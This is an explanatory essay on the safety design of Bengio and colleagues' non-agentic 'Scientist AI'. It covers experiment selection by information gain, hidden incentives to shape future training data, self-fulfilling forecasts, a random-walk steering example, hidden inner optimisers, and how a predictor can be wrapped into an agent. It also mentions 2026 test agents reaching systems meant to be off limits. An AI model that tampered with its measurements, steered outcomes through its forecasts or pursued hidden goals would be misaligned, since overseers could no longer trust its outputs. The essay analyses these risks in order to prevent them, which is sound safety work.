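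Bengio and colleagues also plan to train on simulated cases, but without rewarding the system for reaching an outcome. In the box example, their Predictor would receive the speed of a push and estimate the probability that the box will pass the mark. Training would compare that estimate, which would have no effect on the box, with the simulated result. In reward-driven training, the learner chooses the speed, and training strengthens the choices that bring the box to the mark. Both learners could acquire the same knowledge of friction, but only reward-driven training selects for bringing about a particular result. Consequence-invariant training can use simulated cases as examples, but the safety argument for it doesn't extend to the rewarded learner.

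The difference matters more if confinement can fail. In 2026, AI agents under test accessed real systems that their developers had meant to keep off limits. A developer who uses a simulator to contain a goal-seeking agent has to trust that the confinement will hold, while Bengio and colleagues want a system that would have no goal to pursue if it failed.

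## Experiments chosen by a model and run by people

Practice in a simulator can't reveal facts that nobody built into it, so a learner that lacks such facts needs results from the real world. Under the 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, the model would propose experiments and people would carry them out. Its designers would have to decide how the results may be used to train it.

### From rival theories to a proposed experiment

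The loop starts with a dataset and a posterior over the theories that might explain it. A separate network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments that would help distinguish the theories. The Scientist AI then acts as a guardrail by estimating the probability that a proposed experiment would cause harm, and the system rejects the proposal if the estimate exceeds a threshold. People perform or simulate the experiments that pass and add the results to the dataset. The system then updates its posterior, and the loop repeats.

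The generator favours experiments with a high expected information gain. For a theory T and the result Y of an experiment, this is the mutual information

I(T; Y) = H(T) − E[H(T | Y)]

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The formula takes the current uncertainty about the theory and subtracts the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the result is known.

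Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Experiment A succeeds with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. Either result raises the probability of one theory to 90%, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Experiment B succeeds with probability 0.6 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second. Either result raises the probability of one theory to only 60%, so the expected gain is 0.03 bits. A generator that samples experiments in proportion to their expected gain will sample A about 95% of the time.

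To become at least 99% sure of one theory, an experimenter would need about four runs of A on average, compared with about 59 runs of B. The expected gain from each run shrinks as the experimenter becomes more certain. After one success, a second run of A has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits.

The wet-road example has two causal models, one in which the film's slide rates are the real effects of braking and one with hidden wetness. If the two are equally likely, another hour of film has an expected information gain of zero, because both models predict the same film. A test stop ordered regardless of road conditions has an expected gain of 0.017 bits with gentle braking and 0.068 bits with hard braking. The generator would therefore propose hard braking about four times as often, even though under one of the models it makes a slide twice as likely. Information gain takes no account of what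 happens to the car, so the loop needs a separate safety check.

In any real science there are too many possible experiments to list and score. The 2025 plan would train the generator as a generative flow network, a type of network that learns to produce objects with a probability that rises with their score. A further network would learn to estimate the scores from imaginary cases. For each case, the system picks an experiment, draws a theory from its posterior and draws a result that the theory predicts. The target for that case is

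log₂ [ P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment) ]

For experiment A, a result that fits the sampled theory gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, and a result that doesn't fit gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. The first happens nine times in ten, so the average is 0.53, the same gain as before. The generator can therefore learn which experiments are informative before anyone runs them.

### When the right theory is missing

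Information gain can only compare the theories a system already has. Suppose experiment A succeeds half the time, for a reason that neither theory includes. After 10 successes in 20 runs, the relative probability of the two theories is unchanged. Yet under either theory, the chance of exactly 10 successes was about 6 in a million. The system would detect the problem only if it also checked how well its best theory fitted the results.

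In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) built a loop with such a check. The system keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by Bayes' rule and chooses the experiment on which they disagree most, as an approximation to maximizing mutual information. A language model's only role is to suggest new candidates when the best one predicts poorly.

Murphy tested the system on simulators, allowing up to 25 experiments for the rate of a chemical reaction, 6 for blood glucose and 10 for a nerve cell, including the two or three the system received at the start. He reports that it needed less data than the methods he compared it with. In one example, reaction speed depended on temperature and on a substance that slowed the reaction. After 15 experiments, the system's error was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05, while a comparison system's error was 0.750. In another example, the comparison system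 passed with an error of 0.018. Murphy's system failed with 0.115 because it had chosen a formula that levels off at high concentrations, when the true one keeps rising.

These results support the claim that well-chosen experiments can replace many careless ones. But a simulator runs each experiment exactly as specified, which may not happen in a laboratory.

### AI proposals in human laboratories

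The research organisation FutureHouse tried a similar division of labour in biology. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that looked for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Given only the name of the disease, the agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms to study. Their top choice was helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, they suggested and ranked 30 existing drugs.

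The researchers selected the top five candidates, ran the tests and changed the method. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Robin analysed the data, found that a compound called Y-27632 worked, and recommended measuring which genes it affected. The researchers did so, and the analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

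Robin's analysis found that ripasudil raised the measured effect to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment found 1.75 times. Both found an improvement, but the difference would matter to a doctor deciding whether to pursue the drug. It also shows why Bengio's design needs a careful definition of an observation. It is a fact that the program returned 7.5, and this output supports, but does not establish, the hypothesis that the drug multiplies how much material the cells take up by 7.5.

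Ghareeb and colleagues call this the first autonomous discovery and validation of a new therapeutic candidate by an AI system. The validation was in cells in a dish, not in patients, and experts had to write the prompts that made the data analysis reliable. The first success also drew partly on earlier work, because one of the papers Robin found had already reported that Y-27632 helped such cells. Robin connected that finding to the disease and went on to find a stronger drug.

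Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists then test the ones they find promising. Some of the existing drugs it suggested inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests.

Neither system is a Scientist AI. Robin ranked its drugs by asking a language model which of two proposals had the stronger scientific case, and it had no posterior for calculating information gain. Its goal was also to find a drug that would work, whereas the 2025 plan is to find experiments that would discriminate between theories. These cases show that a model can contribute useful experiments without carrying them out itself, but they don't test the Bayesian part of the plan.

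### Whether people are too slow

Robots can also do the physical work. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days, far more than a person could manage alone. A Bayesian search chose each batch and found mixtures for producing hydrogen with light that were six times as active as those it started with.

Even at that rate, a million experiments would take about 32 years. Much of the delay in a laboratory comes from the time the material itself needs. In Robin's test, the cells spent one hour with the drug and three more with the beads. A robot could not have shortened those steps, only run more dishes at once, which people can also do. For questions like these, choosing better experiments matters more than having robots run them.

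Physical skills are different, because each trial may last less than a second. Han and colleagues' robot arm learned to pick up an object in under 40 minutes of practice. Nobody could have approved each movement in that time, but someone could approve a whole session. Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter learned to hover from 50 rounds of 100 records, with a new plan after each round. A person could feasibly approve each round, even if approving all 5,000 records one at a time would be too much.

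People would then review programs of movements instead of single experiments, and a machine would carry out the programs. This keeps the choice of data under human control, but a reviewer can't foresee everything that might happen during a session. Corrections would have to wait for the next session, which is another reason the design suits medicine and chemistry better than balance or grasping. The owners of a large fleet of robots would face heavy pressure to drop the approvals.

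### Whether looking for information is already a goal

The experiment generator selects experiments because they are expected to reduce uncertainty, so it fits the rough definition of an agent. But its goal is narrow. It concerns the result of only one experiment, and the generator keeps no running total across experiments. Its score also comes from imagined results, so a surprising success in the laboratory doesn't reward it for proposing the experiment.

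Engineers could instead train the generator with a reward based on how much each experiment actually reduced uncertainty. The two versions might propose the same experiments at first, but only the second would learn from the results of the experiments it proposed.

Maximizing mutual information with a fixed theory doesn't encourage a system to make the world dull, as the dark-room objection to active inference suggests a system designed to reduce uncertainty might. If someone jams a sensor so that it always reads zero, the reading is perfectly predictable, but it is the same under every theory and so provides no information gain.

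The danger returns if the experiment can change what it is meant to measure. Suppose a town is equally likely to vote for or against a new bridge. A poll would leave some doubt about the result. Bribing every voter would remove the full one bit of uncertainty, but nobody would learn how the town would have voted without the bribes. The 2025 plan avoids this problem in principle by measuring information gained about theories that explain existing data, and bribing voters provides no information about the opinions they already held. Engineers would have to keep to that definition when writing each question.

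Errors in the estimated gain are harder to avoid. Suppose 999 possible experiments each have a gain of 0.03 bits, and the system wrongly assigns a gain of 0.5 bits to one more, which involves tampering with a measuring device. A generator that always took the highest estimate would choose the tampering every time, while one that sampled in proportion to estimated gain would choose it only 1.6% of the time. But if the estimate were correct and the experiment harmless, proportional sampling would almost always pass over the best experiment. The plan requires only that the probability rise with the gain, so designers could make it rise more steeply, but they would then be relying more on the estimates.

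The 2025 plan offers two remedies for the risk that a system might try to tamper with its sources of information. The first is to exclude tampering from the experiments under consideration. This works well if the system can only choose values for a fixed set of quantities. In Murphy's chemistry tests, for example, it could adjust seven, such as temperature and acidity, and none of them altered the instruments. The remedy works less well if the generator can propose any experiment that can be described in a sentence, because someone then has to recognise tampering in every form it might take. A request to "recalibrate the detector", for instance, could be good practice or a way of corrupting the data.

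The second remedy is to have the model reason about an imaginary world in which its own computations lie outside the experiment. It would then predict no benefit from changing its own code. This protects the code, but not a hospital's records or the people answering a survey, which would still be part of the imaginary world. The imaginary world must also be consistent with the training data. If a question contradicts the data outright, its premise has a probability of zero and, according to the plan, any answer would satisfy the training objective. A milder premise, such as someone deleting the model's answer unread, avoids the contradiction.

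So the remedies reduce the risk without eliminating it, and the safety check and the people in the laboratory have to catch what remains. People are good at refusing plainly dangerous experiments but less likely to spot subtly misleading ones, especially if the model understands the subject better than they do.

### What can return through retraining

Engineers train the next model on a dataset that includes the laboratory results, so a model's proposals influence what its successor learns. Could this bring back the selection for consequences that Bengio's training rule excludes?

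In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose outputs change the data they receive later. A news service that scores its software on predicting clicks wants better predictions, but the score would also improve if the software drove away readers whose clicks were hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to influence data in this way hidden if the learner does not act on it. They found that changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive, even when the measure of success stays the same.

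In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying on the next step. If each number normally has a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has a total average squared error of 2. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so it lowers its total error by predicting the second number less accurately.

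Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which pushes the second prediction back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had smaller errors later, so the procedure copied them. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent copying.

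A second test showed that an outer selection procedure isn't always necessary. The learner chose between defecting and cooperating, which lost half a point immediately but gained a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues set it to value only the immediate reward, so it should have defected. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, nevertheless kept cooperating in three of five runs. The previous action was a confounder, like the wetness of the road. The algorithm usually repeated that action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the point gained from cooperating a step earlier, and the algorithm counted that point toward the value of the present action.

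Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment mostly solved the problem in these tests, because a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier behaviour. It did not work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence readers, so it shows how selection can amplify that influence but does not measure how strong it is in practice.

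Bengio and colleagues address the problem by adding the results of a Predictor's answers only to the dataset of a later run. They argue that, because the current run's dataset is already fixed, that run gives the Predictor no reward for manipulating future data. Krueger and colleagues' first test supports this reasoning for a single learner under ordinary training.

As with the models that published slide warnings, the weak point is the choice between versions. Suppose a company uses two versions of a medical Predictor in two groups of hospitals, and one version's advice leads doctors to give nearly everyone the same treatment, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. A year later, the company retrains each version on records from the hospitals that used it and keeps the one with the lower training error. This amounts to one slow round of population-based training, and it favours the version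 that made its data easier to predict, even though each error is calculated on a fixed dataset.

This breaks Bengio's training rule, but an auditor who checked only that each run used a fixed dataset would miss it. The company could avoid the violation by comparing both versions on the same records, collected before it released either version. It could also start each run from new random weights. Population-based training copies a learner's weights as well as its settings, so starting from new weights would remove one way for a successful influence to pass to the next generation.

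Retraining on new results is therefore compatible with the rule, provided that nobody judges a model by how its predecessor changed the data. But the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such retraining. Bengio and colleagues don't analyze cases where someone engineers the data collection to steer the Predictor, or the safety of any agent built around it. A laboratory that let a learned generator choose its experiments for years would need a separate argument covering the whole sequence of models and the people who decide which ones to keep.

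## Whether a model that predicts the effects of actions is itself an agent

An action-conditioned world model predicts what an action would do but doesn't choose the action. A few lines of ordinary code can add the choosing:

```
function choose(state):
    for each action in available_actions:
        forecast = predict(state, action)
        value of action = average of score(outcome) over forecast
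    return the action with the highest value

repeat:
    state = read_sensors()
    carry_out(choose(state))
```

Training produces only `predict`. A programmer supplies the score for outcomes, the search over actions, and the connection to sensors and motors. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner works this way, scoring outcomes by their distance to a goal picture.

Suppose the model has the correct interventional figures for the filmed road, where a car slides in 22.5% of gentle stops and 45% of hard ones. If a stop scores 1 without a slide and 0 with one, gentle braking has an expected score of 0.775 and hard braking 0.55, so the program brakes gently. If a stunt team swapped the two scores, the program would brake hard using the same predictions, because the scores determine its goal.

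Zhu notes that world models which generate actions as well as future observations blur the boundary between predicting and acting. A language model trained only on human text can also act without a separate search. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that a user can put a goal in the prompt and let the model continue with what a person pursuing that goal would probably write. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tries both a separate world model for language agents and one combined with the agent.

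### Three tests for agency

By the rough definition used so far, an agent selects actions because of the outcomes it expects. Only the complete program meets this definition, because the bare predictor doesn't select anything. Stricter definitions mostly classify these two systems the same way but differ about others.

Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, but a classifier trained with extra weight on one class has a preference. For example, if training counted every slide twice, the model's best answer for hard braking would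 rise from 45% to 62%. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all three pillars. Their design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and to limit affordances to reporting probabilities.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The complete program passes this test if the test covers training as well as use, because if hard braking had been safer, the training records would have shown it and the program would have braked hard. The bare predictor's answers would also have changed, but only because the facts about braking had changed. The test for the predictor is whether its answers would differ if giving them had other effects, for example if a high forecast caused a power cut. A predictor trained on a fixed record would give the same forecast,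 so it fails. The classifier that counts slides twice also fails, despite its preference, because its answers would stay the same too.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure instead of a yes-or-no test. It compares how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal and by assuming that it chooses at random. With k possible actions, the result in bits is the average of

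log₂(k × p(a))

where p(a) is the probability of the chosen action a under the best-fitting model of an imperfect goal-seeker. For the goal of not sliding, a driver who always brakes gently scores 1 bit. One who does so three times in four scores 0.19 bits, and one who tosses a coin scores 0.

The table applies the three approaches to the predictor, the complete program, and a brake that an engineer has wired to press gently every time.

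| System | Pillars present | Kenton and colleagues' test | Goal-directedness towards not sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor whose forecasts affect nothing | Intelligence | Not an agent | 0 bits |
| Brake wired to press gently | Slight affordances | Not an agent | 1 bit |
| Complete program | All three | Agent | 1 bit |

The wired brake scores 1 bit because its behaviour fits the goal perfectly, although it would still press gently if that caused slides. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test only if the system under test included the engineer, who would have wired it differently if pressing gently caused slides.

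Whether the predictor counts as an agent also depends on which goal we consider. Its answers fit the goal of low training error very well, and training it to minimize a different error would have produced different answers. In that sense, a trained predictor can count as an agent that pursues accuracy on its training questions. Its safety depends on whether it also pursues outcomes beyond those questions.

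### Theorems that lead from agents to models

Two theorems connect agents with world models, and both assume a competent agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a decision-maker must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to that environment. If the decisions are optimal, the model is exact.

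The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows which change has occurred and that different environments call for different decisions. It also assumes that the decision doesn't alter the circumstances that determine how good it is. A program that only diagnoses patients meets this last condition, so the theorem's "agents" include systems that many people would call predictors.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the world. They address a claim that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can then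 calculate P, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method gives the agent goals that it can reach in two ways, and its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For example, we could ask a driver on a wet road to make 100 gentle stops and either slide at most r times or slide more than r times. The driver's first move must show which option they are attempting. If a competent driver switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches about 40, we can infer that gentle braking leads to a slide in about 40% of wet stops.

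If P = 0.4, an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.2 that handles goals of n = 101 steps has an error of less than 8 percentage points in its model. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that handles goals of 1,001 steps, the error is less than 7 points. Pursuing long goals therefore requires an accurate model even if the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the bound allows the first agent an error of 0.5 points, five times the true value.

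Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't usefully bound these probabilities by observing the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state. If such a driver brakes gently, we learn that gentle braking is at least as likely to succeed as hard braking, but not how likely either is to succeed.

The assumptions are restrictive. The world must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and its rules must never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as a fatal crash. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the role of chance and agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues report that their methods recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

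"Contain" here means only that one can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices across many goals. The network need not have a separate part that stores them. The theorem also does not show that a simple function could read them from the network's activations, which Li and colleagues' criteria for a world model require.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the 2025 theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. It doesn't follow that a system with a world model is an agent. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem recovers a model from a policy and a goal. A model alone doesn't determine a policy, as the careful driver and the stunt team show.

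The 2025 proof also holds however the agent was trained, whether by practising in the world or by learning from other people's recordings, so it gives no reason to think that a learner must act.

### Whether the best predictors will be agents

Agency might make a system better at predicting, even if prediction and agency are separate in principle. Gwern Branwen argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay about "tool" systems that only supply information while people decide and act. Part of his argument is economic, since a system is more useful to its owner if it can act without waiting for approval. The other part is about intelligence. A learner has to decide which data to study, how long to compute, which databases or programs to consult, and what new data to collect. Methods that learn to choose actions can also learn to make these choices, so Branwen expects agents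 to become better at both prediction and action.

The gain from choosing data can be large. Suppose a car starts to skid at one of 1,024 speed settings and skids at every higher one. A tester who halves the remaining range with each run will find the threshold in 10 runs, while one who fixes the schedule in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it. But Eberhardt and colleagues found that choosing experiments one by one doesn't improve the worst case for causal graphs.

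But the tester's rule doesn't favor any particular threshold. A few lines of code can carry it out, and the predictor can learn from the results without choosing anything. Branwen's argument is stronger when nobody can write down a good rule and a network has to learn one. Bengio and colleagues would allow a component that chooses tools and is judged by the Predictor's training error. That component has a goal, though a narrow one. How much harm it could do depends on its options. It has little influence over the world if it can only choose among stored records, but much more if it can send messages to people.

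Branwen's expectation about the industry has held up well, since developers now train their leading language models to act. We can't tell from this how much of the change came from better prediction and how much from customer demand for systems that act.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence events through its answers even if nobody attaches a score or a search to it. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of running out of petrol, but a published forecast above 50% would start panic buying and raise the chance to 95%. Either forecast, 30% or 95%, would be correct once published, and the choice between them largely decides whether the town runs out.

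Rewarding accuracy would favour the wrong forecast. The expected squared error is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.05 for the 95% forecast, so a system rewarded for accuracy measured after publication would learn to publish the 95% forecast and start the panic. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable.

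Consequence-invariant training removes this reward but still leaves two consistent forecasts. Choosing between them still means choosing between outcomes, but in the 2026 design the scaffold around the Predictor does this by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest to consistency.

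Users could instead ask what would happen if the answer were deleted unread. The answer then can't influence the event it describes, but it may be wrong once people read it. In the slide warning example, the forecast would be 40%, but publishing it would lower the chance to 28% because people would drive more carefully.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk in their 2026 paper to illustrate what consequence-invariance can prevent. A counter starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast for that step, but can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast between those limits is therefore correct once published.

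A predictor could use this freedom to steer the counter to +10. It would forecast a 3/4 chance of moving right whenever the counter was below 10, and a 1/4 chance whenever it was above. The counter would drift right by half a step per move, reach +10 after 20 moves on average, and then stay nearby. Every forecast would be accurate, so no test of accuracy could detect the steering.

In this example, swapping left and right turns each possible future into one that is equally probable under the prior, and a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two alike. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of moving right from position z, minus 1/2. The symmetry requires

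b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) = 0

To steer the counter to +10 from either side of zero, the Predictor would need b = 1/4 at both 5 and −5. The equation rules this out, because a Predictor that pushes the counter right at 5 must push it left equally hard at −5. It would therefore pull the counter towards +10 on one side of zero and towards −10 on the other. From 0, the counter would be equally likely to end up near either.

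Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. First, it doesn't prevent steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A Predictor that pushes left at 5 and right at −5 satisfies the equation and keeps the counter near 0. Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries turn the target into a different outcome that the Predictor's queries can describe. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many such symmetries there are in realistic cases.

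The shortage of symmetries is likely to matter more in practice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that swapping an event with its opposite usually doesn't produce a symmetry. A future in which the petrol runs out differs in many other ways from one in which it doesn't, and the two are rarely equally probable.

The formal requirement also applies to the training process, not to each Predictor it produces. Training does not systematically bias a Predictor towards +10 over −10, but uneven errors in a trained Predictor could still break the symmetry by accident.

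### Goals that arise inside a predictor

Training might also produce a goal that nobody rewarded. To predict people well, a network has to predict their plans, and in learning to do this it might develop an "inner optimiser", a part of the network that searches for ways to bring about some outcome. But a network can model planners without being one, just as a program can predict where burglaries will happen without planning any.

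Bengio and colleagues expect their training to discourage hidden goals. A theory that includes a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, so the prior gives it a lower probability. Computing power used for a secret plan would also leave less for accurate prediction. In the 2026 paper they add that a dangerous inner optimiser would either show up in the system's written explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which would raise the training error. They accept that the explanations might not reveal everything, because the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words.

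Coordinated errors raise the training error more when the relevant questions appear more often in training. If a harmful plan needed wrong answers to 100 questions out of a billion equally weighted ones, those answers would barely affect the average. The design therefore requires safety questions, as a group, to have at least a minimum weight in training. If the group is large, a few decisive questions within it could still have very little effect on the training error.

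### Turning a predictor into an agent

A Predictor without goals can still become part of an agent if somebody supplies the missing parts. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. The user's program would repeatedly query the Predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and add the resulting observations to the next query. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the program could store a log and include it in each one. The 2026 paper also states that its guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system.

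Whether a model is an agent is therefore a different question from how easily someone could make it into one. The first depends on what the model does and how training shaped it, and the second on who can query it, how often, and whether they can bypass the guardrail. A predictor might fail every test of agency in the table, yet a dozen lines of code could be enough to build it into a larger program that passes them.

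The resulting agent might perform poorly. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences to compare, and a thorough search tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Asking the Predictor what a skilled person would do avoids the search, but the agent then depends on what the Predictor has learned about skilled people. More accurate prediction reduces both problems, so improving the Predictor also makes it a better component for an agent.

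Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring a goal of its own. Someone who copied the network's weights could still add one, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and laws.
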